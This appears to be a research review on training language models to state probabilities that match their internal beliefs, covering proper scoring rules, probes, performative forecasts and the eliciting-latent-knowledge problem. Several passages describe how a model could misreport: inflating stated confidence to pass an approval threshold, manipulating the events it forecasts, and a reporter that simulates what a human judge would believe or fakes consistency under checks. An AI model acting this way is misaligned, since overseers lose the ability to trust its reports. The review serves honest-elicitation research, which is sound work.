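# Training language models to state probabilities that match their internal beliefs, using resolved outcomes and proper scoring rules

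## Stated probabilities, internal beliefs and how forecasts are scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If asked how likely a claim is, or how likely its own answer is to be right, the model will write a number, called its stated probability or stated confidence. Ordinary training does little to make this number meaningful, so researchers have begun to train models directly on the probabilities they state. Once the truth is known, researchers code it as 1 for true or 0 for false (the resolved outcome), score the stated probability against it, and adjust the model toward better scores.

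In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions and asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. The model answered 57.2% correctly but stated a confidence of 95% or more on 97.7% of all the questions. The few lower figures barely helped separate right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Other signals from the same model were more informative. The spread of probability over the first token of the answer picked out the right answer in 70% of pairs, and a small classifier reading the network's internal activity did so in 80%.

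Other small models behave much the same way. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Cacioli asked seven of them for a percentage with a similarly bare prompt, and on average 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95% or higher. Frontier models vary more. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model stated about 98% confidence in its top confidence band but was right about 82% of the time. In the same audit's clean condition, an Anthropic model's stated confidence was close to its accuracy.

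### Estimating an internal belief

A model's internal belief is the probability that its internal workings imply, regardless of the probability it states. Researchers can't observe this belief directly, so they estimate it from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated answers, or with a probe. Any of these estimates can be wrong.

Token probabilities are the measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation, because the model has already assigned a probability to each token of its answer. Averaging them, usually with a geometric mean so that long answers are not penalized for their length, gives a score. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) points out that these probabilities are assigned to words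 rather than to propositions, which are what beliefs are about. A model can affirm that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms and ignoring irrelevant words still leaves "probably" and "perhaps", and there is no obvious rule for combining a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

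In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four question sets. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, so no simple rescaling would reconcile the two sets of probabilities.

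Estimating confidence from agreement among samples avoids the problem of wording. If a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and 95 replies name Fincher, the estimate is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%. But the user chooses the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw, and a low enough temperature makes almost any model look certain. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the trained model's unmodified distribution, but even then they find no positive reason to think that the spread of replies tracks a belief. A model can also give a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

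A self-consistency score depends on what the study counts as agreement. Cacioli reports that "self-consistency" over ten samples separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where chance is 0.5. But this measure counts how many samples matched the answer key, so it can't be computed without the key. The result shows that the model tends to get the same questions right every time.

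A probe is a small classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times, recorded the fraction of correct answers, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to that fraction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information about accuracy, but weaker evidence of a belief, because the researchers used the correct answers to fit the probe and the model may not use the information it finds. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), argue that to count as belief-like, an internal representation should be accurate,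 cohere across related claims, work uniformly across topics, and play a part in what the model does.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives a reason for caution about interpreting probes. Tran fitted a probe to first answers, froze it, and tracked its reading as a simulated user pushed back. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reading rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it stuck to a wrong one, which would not happen if the probe simply measured truth. Among the other models, there was some support for this pattern only on Llama-3-8B. On four others, it did not hold up on new questions.

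The estimates also disagree with one another. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces. On a set of expert questions where the model QwQ-32B got 11% right, its average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling. Some of that spread arises because the token-based score has no natural upper limit and the researchers had to rescale it to between 0 and 1. Still, anyone trying to match stated confidence to internal belief has to say which estimate they mean. One explanation for such disagreements, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), is that stated and token-based confidence are "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

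Capable models, at least, may nonetheless have consistent internal beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden number that underlies many responses. They gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of the responses they inferred one number per case, then used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often. Stated probabilities measured the hidden number fairly well, especially in the strongest models, so the small-model results above probably exaggerate the problem for frontier models.

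### Factual and faithful calibration

Factual calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims it states at 70% are true. Faithful calibration instead means that the stated probability matches the model's internal belief, whether or not that belief is accurate.

Suppose a model internally assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims, and 60 of the claims are true. Writing "90%" every time would be faithful to the model's belief but factually miscalibrated, while writing "60%" would be factually calibrated but unfaithful. No stated probability can be both faithful and factually calibrated until the internal belief improves.

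*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that faithfulness is the more attainable goal because it depends only on the model's internal state and does not require the model to detect its own errors. The paper classes a wrong answer as an honest mistake if the model is internally sure of it and states it with confidence. Faithfulness also applies to each answer separately, whereas factual calibration is a property of a whole batch. Which standard matters more depends on whether the reader wants to know about the world or about the model. A doctor deciding whether to order a test, for example, has little use for 90% estimates that come true 60% of the time, even if they match the model's internal confidence.

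### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The most common example is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Training usually maximises a reward, so it uses the negative of this loss, the Brier reward.

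That the Brier loss is proper takes a few lines to prove. Let a forecaster believe that a claim is true with probability *p*, and report *q*. With probability *p* the outcome is 1 and the loss is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* the outcome is 0 and the loss is *q*². The expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*².

Adding and subtracting *p*² gives

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

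The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects the forecaster's own uncertainty and does not depend on the reported probability *q*. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *q* = *p*. For a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.2², which raises the expected loss to 0.25, and reporting 1 adds 0.3², which raises it to 0.30.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: log *q* if the claim is true and log(1 − *q*) if it is false. Its expected value is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Setting the slope to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which holds only at *q* = *p*, so the log score is also proper. It behaves very differently near the extremes, because it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome nears zero.

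Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, does not encourage honest reports. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). This is linear in *q*, so the forecaster minimizes it by reporting 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when *p* is below.

For a belief of 0.7, the expected scores are:

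| Report *q* | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **−0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | **0.30** |

The algebra holds whether *p* stands for the forecaster's belief or for the true frequency. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), treat the two readings in separate exercises, one on honesty and one on accuracy. The readings give different results when the belief is wrong, as with the model whose internals put 0.9 on claims that are true 60% of the time. If that belief were right, stating 0.9 would bring an average penalty of 0.09 per claim. The actual average is 0.24 + 0.3² = 0.33, and stating 0.6 would lower it to 0.24. Because training uses real outcomes, it directly pushes stated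 probabilities toward the true frequency, which is factual calibration. Showing that it also leads to faithful calibration takes a further argument.

### Calibration error and ranking

The Brier loss combines calibration and ranking, which evaluators like to measure separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy on average. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size, so a perfect score is zero. AUROC, the pairwise measure in the Gemma case, measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

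Imagine three models that each answer the same ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 98% on the six right, 92% on the four wrong | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| C | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, yet every answer it gives 92% is wrong. Its ECE is the gap between average confidence (95.6%) and accuracy (60%) when all ten answers are put in one group from 90% to 100%. Splitting that group at 95% would raise the ECE to 0.38, because ECE depends partly on how the evaluator groups the answers.

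B's fault is much easier to repair than A's. A lookup table that turns 98% into 100% and 92% into 0% would make B perfect on these ten questions, but no relabelling can make A's identical numbers informative. C is closer to real systems. Of its 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 12 are in the correct order, 10 are ties and 2 are reversed. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, also at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means withholding 52% of the correct ones.

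This split also appears in practice. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a model that answered 63.0% of a set of multi-step questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while its answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72. Their ECEs were almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.36 respectively.

### How training changes the stated number

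Fine-tuning on examples adjusts a model's weights to make the desired output for each prompt more probable. To train confidence this way, someone has to decide in advance what confidence each example should state. Cacioli, for instance, used 5% when none of ten sampled answers was correct and 95% when all ten were.

Reinforcement learning does not require a target number. A reward function scores the model's own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt gets no reward.

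Damani and colleagues build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and reinforces the outputs that score above it. Suppose two outputs are scored with the Brier reward and give the same wrong answer, one at 60% confidence and the other at 90%. Their rewards are −0.36 and −0.81, the average is −0.585, and the update favours the 60% output. If the shared answer is right, the rewards are −0.16 and −0.01, and the update favours the 90% output. A single question therefore provides very little evidence about which confidence the model should have stated.

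## When scoring against outcomes brings out the model's own belief, and when it does not

The argument that outcome scoring makes a model honest assumes that the model behaves like an idealised forecaster. This forecaster has a belief *p*, reports the probability *q* that maximises its expected score, and cannot influence the outcome. Under the Brier loss, reporting *q* instead of *p* raises its expected loss by (*q* − *p*)², so it reports *p*. If training turned a language model into such a forecaster, we could read its belief from the number it wrote, without inspecting the network.

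Training makes higher-scoring reports more likely, and the model's belief doesn't appear in the calculation. The formal definitions in this field also concern factual calibration rather than belief. Damani and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if the expected score is best when the stated confidence matches the true probability of the outcome. *ConfTuner* (2025), which fine-tunes models on a version of the Brier loss, proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token nearest to the true chance that its answer is correct.

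Some evidence also suggests that language models are not score maximisers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers while leaving models free to abstain. Average stated confidence hardly changed, as it should if the models were reporting honestly, since a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. But the models also kept answering when, by their own stated confidence, abstaining would have given a better expected score. Their confidence therefore did not stay steady because they were doing the calculation that the imagined forecaster performs.

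### Why finer beliefs score better

A better argument for honesty doesn't need the model to maximise anything. It treats the model's internal beliefs as information that training can exploit.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of its claims and 0.5 to the other half, and 90% and 50% of those claims, respectively, are true. Since 70% of all the claims are true, the model would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 70% every time. Its average Brier loss would be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states its beliefs instead, it loses 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the average squared distance between 70% and the model's beliefs.

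The same holds for any set of accurate beliefs, since reports that differ from them score worse by the average squared difference between the two. The model therefore earns some reward for every distinction it can draw between more and less likely claims, and training can most easily find such distinctions in what the network already computes. This is a reason to expect outcome scoring to bring out internal beliefs, and calibration alone would not provide it.

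*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from a fellowship project on AI safety, found, as expected, that reinforcement learning with a Brier reward on event forecasts improved both calibration and resolution (the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones), while supervised fine-tuning improved resolution less and made calibration worse. But this result doesn't show whether the extra resolution came from the model stating what it already believed or from it learning to forecast better.

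### When the belief is wrong, or belongs to someone else

The argument above assumed that the model's beliefs are accurate. The model discussed earlier, whose internals put 0.9 on claims that are true 60% of the time, doesn't meet that assumption. Stating 0.6 gives it a lower average loss than stating 0.9 (0.24 against 0.33), so training pushes the stated probability down to 0.6.

The model can come to state 60% in two ways. Its belief can fall to 0.6, which makes the report both accurate and faithful, or its belief can stay at 0.9 while it learns to write "60%" whenever it believes 0.9. The loss is 0.24 either way, so the feedback doesn't favour the faithful solution. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model was better calibrated than the probabilities the model wrote, so internal and stated estimates can differ.

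A consistent discount arguably does little harm. If the model turns every 0.9 into 0.6 and every 0.7 into 0.5, the stated number still rises and falls with the belief, and anyone who knows the conversion can undo it. The conversion is harder to undo if the discount depends on the topic, because a stated 0.6 could then stand for several different beliefs.

Another reply is that 0.9 may no longer be the model's belief. A doctor who feels 90% sure of a diagnosis, knows that such feelings have been right 60% of the time, and tells the patient "60%" isn't lying. Her feeling is one piece of evidence, and 60% is what she believes after weighing it. Whether a model resembles the doctor depends on which number guides the rest of its behaviour. If it looks things up and hedges its advice as someone 60% sure would, the learned discount has become part of its belief, but if it still acts as though the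 claim were nearly certain, only the number it states has changed. Outcome scoring can't distinguish these cases because it scores only the stated number.

A model could also score well by copying someone else's probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, point out that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual" without sharing that individual's beliefs. They thought this unlikely in their case because GPT-3's strengths differed so much from a person's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse on arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. A person's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to whether GPT-3's answers were right.

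That defence is weaker for forecasts of world events. The chance of an election result doesn't depend on who is forecasting it, so a good human forecaster's number is worth copying. The arithmetic of the first case still limits imitation. If the imitated person would say 70% about everything and the model can accurately separate events with a 90% chance from those with a 50% chance, copying adds 0.04 per question to the model's expected loss. Imitation can persist under this scoring when the imitated forecaster is at least as well informed as the model. A model that can work out what such a forecaster would say, and has reason to trust it, arguably ought to believe that number anyway.

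A model can also get more reward by misreporting its belief when something besides the score depends on the report. Suppose a system may act without human approval only if it reports at least 80% confidence, and gets an extra reward of 0.05 for acting. If its belief is 0.7, reporting 0.8 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its expected Brier loss but brings the extra 0.05. Inflating the report to 0.8 increases the total expected reward for any belief between about 0.58 and 0.8. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses this combination of a proper score and a confidence threshold, and calls the result strategic inflation. Removing the extra reward for acting would remove the incentive to inflate, which is easy in a forecasting exercise but harder in a product whose developers want it to finish tasks.

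### Forecasts that change the event

The discussion so far has assumed that the stated probability does not affect the event, but published forecasts often do affect what they predict. A prediction of a bank run can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and a prediction of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid a road. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

If a forecaster's report of *q* makes the probability of an event 0.2 + 0.6*q*, then 0.5 is the only report that equals the probability it produces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty, because the forecaster still believes it after making it.

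Writing *f* for the chance that results from the report, the expected Brier loss is again *f* − 2*fq* + *q*². Putting in *f* = 0.2 + 0.6*q* gives

0.2 + 0.2*q*(1 − *q*).

The loss is largest at *q* = 0.5 and smallest at 0 and 1, so the only honest report also scores worst. We can see why by splitting the loss into a part for misreporting, (*q* − *f*)², and a part for the event's own uncertainty, *f*(1 − *f*).

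| Report *q* | Resulting chance *f* | Misreporting | Uncertainty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

Reporting 0 when the resulting chance is 20% misstates the probability and adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. But the report also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the uncertainty term of the penalty by 0.09. This reduction is possible only because the report influences the event; otherwise, the uncertainty term would be the same for every report.

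Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there is some form of influence under which only one fixed point exists and a different report scores better. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast fulfils itself exactly. Every report is then honest, but the rule scores some higher than others, typically the more extreme ones. They then weaken the influence very slightly, so that only one honest report remains. The scores barely change, so the forecaster still prefers a report that is no longer honest. They also prove that if the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1.

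For the Brier score with two outcomes, their condition for a best report strictly between 0 and 1 comes down to

*q* − *f*(*q*) = *s*(*q* − ½),

where *s* is the slope of *f*, or how much the event's chance moves per unit of report. The left side is the size of the misstatement. It vanishes only if the report has no influence or happens to be one half (and in the example above, one half satisfies the condition but is the worst report). With weak influence the distortion is small. If the event's chance is 0.56 + 0.2*q*, the honest report is 0.70 and the best-scoring one is about 0.77, after which the event has a chance of 0.71. The gain in expected loss is tiny, from 0.210 to 0.207. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn linear influence, the average distance between the best report and the distribution it produced was 0.10, which is large enough to matter to someone relying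 on the forecast.

Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For two-outcome questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. However, these rules make the stakes very uneven: accuracy near 2/3 can matter exponentially more than accuracy near 1/2. They prove that any rule with this guarantee has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

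The most important reply here is that ordinary training gives a model no chance to learn this kind of manipulation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a typical case, trains a 14-billion-parameter model to report a probability for an event and rewards it with the negative Brier loss. If the event has already happened, nothing the model writes can affect it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse a forecaster that learns only to match its reports to its expectations, taking the state of the world as given at each step. In the first example, such a forecaster starting at 0.9 would move to 0.74, the event's chance given that report, then to 0.64, and continue down to the honest 0.5.

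This procedure removes the incentive to misreport, but when there are several fixed points, the one the forecaster reaches depends on where it happens to start. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's forecast of a bank run that would be self-consistent at 10%, 60% or 90%. Under repeated adjustment, a forecaster that starts just below 60% drifts to 10%, and one that starts just above drifts to 90%. Both end up reporting honestly, but at 90% the bank probably fails. A forecaster that deliberately maximised its score would be no better at avoiding this, because the Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally.

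Treutlein and Hudson add that the safe result depends on the training method. Policy gradients, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO, can reward a report for its effect on the event if the event is still open. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes FutureWorld, a system that lets a model research open questions and rewards it once they resolve. A small model's unpublished forecasts presumably don't affect the news, but the same design could reward a widely read forecaster for influencing the events it forecasts.

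Training on past events may not be enough either. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways manipulation could appear without anyone training for it. A model might learn to search among possible reports for the one with the best expected score, and keep doing so after deployment, when its reports do have effects. Or developers and markets might favour the models whose forecasts come true, whatever the reason. These possibilities are hypothetical, and the evidence above that models don't optimise against their stated confidence counts somewhat against the first, though more capable models may behave differently.

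#### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Another remedy is to ask for forecasts that take the reaction into account. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and an outbreak always happens without it, no single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

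But conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work in which a company must choose between two campaigns, with 50% and 25% chances of success, and always runs the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company runs the first campaign and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first campaign and an honest 25% for the second, the company runs the second and the expected loss is only 0.19. The company never runs the first campaign, so the false 20% is never checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how the forecast affects the decision, ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation.

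They propose two ways around the difficulty. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a proper score too small to change the decision. This requires the decision-maker to write down what counts as a good outcome and to know how far apart the options are. The other is to score only the misreporting part of the loss and ignore the uncertainty part. In the example with *f* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, the misreporting part is (0.2 − 0.4*q*)², which is zero at the honest report of 0.5 and positive everywhere else. But the scorer has to estimate this part, and the proposed estimator needs at least two outcomes produced under the same forecast, which a one-time event such as an election can't provide.

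Hudson's own solution is to make forecasters compete by giving each one its ordinary proper score minus the average score of the others. Steering the company toward a more predictable campaign then gains a forecaster nothing, because it raises everyone's ordinary score together. Hudson proves that under suitable decision rules, and assuming that the forecasters all know the true probabilities, the company ends up with its preferred option and an honest forecast for it. In toy experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

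GRPO's comparison of each reward with the group's average has the same form as Hudson's score if every report in the group is scored against the same outcome. A report that made the event more predictable would then raise the rewards of similar reports along with its own. This protection against rewarding influence would disappear if a simulation reran the event separately for each report, because each report's influence would then raise only its own reward.

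### When nobody can check the outcome

Some questions never resolve, and on others the person who records the answer may be mistaken. When the recorder may be mistaken, a proper score rewards the model for stating the probability that the recorder will write "true", which may be very different from the probability that the claim is true.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), centred a research programme on the problem of getting an AI to report what it has represented internally. Its example is an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some series of actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture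 correctly, the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering.

The natural approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases simple enough for them to judge with confidence, hoping it will be honest about harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well on correctly labelled cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, and if the person mislabels some of the training data, the human simulator scores better.

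Proper scoring rules don't help here. Suppose the predictor internally assigns a 5% probability to the diamond being safe, because the thief has installed a convincing fake, but there is a 95% chance that a human judge will record it as safe. Scored against the judge's record, a direct translator that reports 5% has an expected Brier loss of 0.86, while a human simulator that reports 95% has an expected loss of 0.05. Optimising the score more precisely therefore trains the reporter to predict the judge more closely.

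Resolved outcomes are a partial answer, which favours training on forecasts. Christiano and colleagues accept that labels would favour the direct translator if they came from a source better than human judgment and covered cases that would have fooled a person. Questions about future events supply such labels. A model that only simulates what a person would have predicted scores worse than one that states a better-informed belief, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the 0.9s and 0.5s.

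"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" questions whether any such data can be enough. Suppose a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result truthfully. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but a reporter that reasoned as well as possible using only human concepts would get them right. That reporter would still fail on the first attack that relied on physics no human understands. Forecasting data has a similar gap, because it includes only events that somebody eventually managed to verify. Where the records are correct, "what is true" and "what the record will eventually show" have the same answer on every training question, so the training can't teach the difference.

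Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the direct translator, and find a possible failure for each. A penalty on complexity could count against the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but it could count even more against the direct translator if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state to choose randomly among answers a person would find believable.

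These counterexamples are meant to show only that a method could fail. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a proposal if there is any plausible case in which it would fail, however unlikely, because it seeks methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. In practice, gradient descent will find one particular reporter, and according to the report it isn't obvious which. Direct translation may well be easier to learn, since the predictor has already done the inference. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

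Experiments on related questions suggest some caution about the hope that training on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained and tested models on tasks sorted into ten levels of difficulty, and found that training helped less as the gap between training and test difficulty grew. That study measured accuracy, and a model might stay honest on hard questions even when it lacks the skill to answer them correctly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) is more directly relevant. It tested methods for getting true answers from models using either no labels or only easy ones, on data that contained a conspicuous feature other than truth. That feature made every prompting and probing method in the study perform worse, and combining several predictors helped only partly. What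 a human judge would say is a conspicuous feature of this kind, so a method could pick it up instead of truth.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range from poor to strong, rather than training it to satisfy one fixed standard. At deployment, the user asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model extrapolating beyond the best oversight it was trained with, and doing so toward the truth.

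### Consistency in place of outcomes

If a question has no usable outcome, the model's answers to related questions can still show that its probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so its total Brier loss will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it had given 50% to both, the loss would have been 0.50. The loss is higher whichever claim is true, so an evaluator can tell that the model could have done better without knowing the outcome.

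*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures this by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market with a logarithmic scoring rule, then calculating how much profit a trader could guarantee whatever happened. For the pair of 60% forecasts, the guaranteed profit is about 0.04, and the paper counts a check as failed at 0.01 or more. A pair of 55% forecasts would narrowly fail. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to whole sets of events, using a linear program to find the best guaranteed profit. It applies this method to events that have not yet resolved and finds that coherence varies considerably among recent models. It also suggests using the measure as a training reward, since it gives an exact score for a whole set of forecasts at once.

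How well consistency can replace outcomes as a training signal depends on how closely consistency and accuracy go together. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews earlier work in which more consistent models were also more accurate forecasters, and in which reinforcement learning on outcomes reduced inconsistency without aiming to. The benefit seems to run mostly from outcome training to consistency. In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, training on forecasting outcomes improved consistency, but none of the setups that trained on something else, including consistency, improved forecasting accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect, because accurate probabilities have to be consistent with one another, but probabilities can be consistent and still wildly inaccurate. For example, a model that assigns 50% to every claim and its negation passes every negation check.

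Consistency can do more when the truth is already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of labels that the model judged consistent with one another. It tested this method on a comparison task at which pretrained models far outperform people, whose labels were only 60% accurate. The method drew out this ability more fully than prompting the models with the human labels did. But when the researchers defined "better" poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It finds the concept that is natural to the model, and with a human simulator it is unclear whether that concept is truth or something like expert opinion.

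The most developed version of this worry is in ARC's report. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. If two almost identical scenes both involve tampering but it is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there is probably simulating a human viewer. They object that a bad reporter could learn to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They are much less sure that the strategy would be easy to carry out. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons without knowing which ones the checker will make, and they think it quite possible that some check would make honest answers take less computation than dishonest ones.

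## Training only the stated confidence

The simplest way to use resolved outcomes is to train only the confidence the model states after each answer, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. Because the answer is fixed before the model states its confidence, the stated confidence can't influence the outcome. For the same reason, the model can't improve its score by answering badly on purpose.

### Labels from measured accuracy

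Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, were the first to report a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, subdivided them by number format and number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. They then used that accuracy as the confidence label for training. If GPT-3 solved 19% of the problems of some type, every training example of that type was labeled "19%", whether its answer was right or wrong.

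Each label reflects GPT-3's accuracy on a type of question, so even "10 × 10 = 100" gets a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Training on these labels can also teach the model to ignore what it knows about individual answers. If GPT-3 gets one of two similar questions right and can tell which, stating 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would give a Brier loss of zero. But the label for both is 50%, so training penalizes the better report. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this. As training went on, the model's stated confidence kept moving closer to the labels while its Brier loss on individual answers stopped improving, and they stopped training after about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples.

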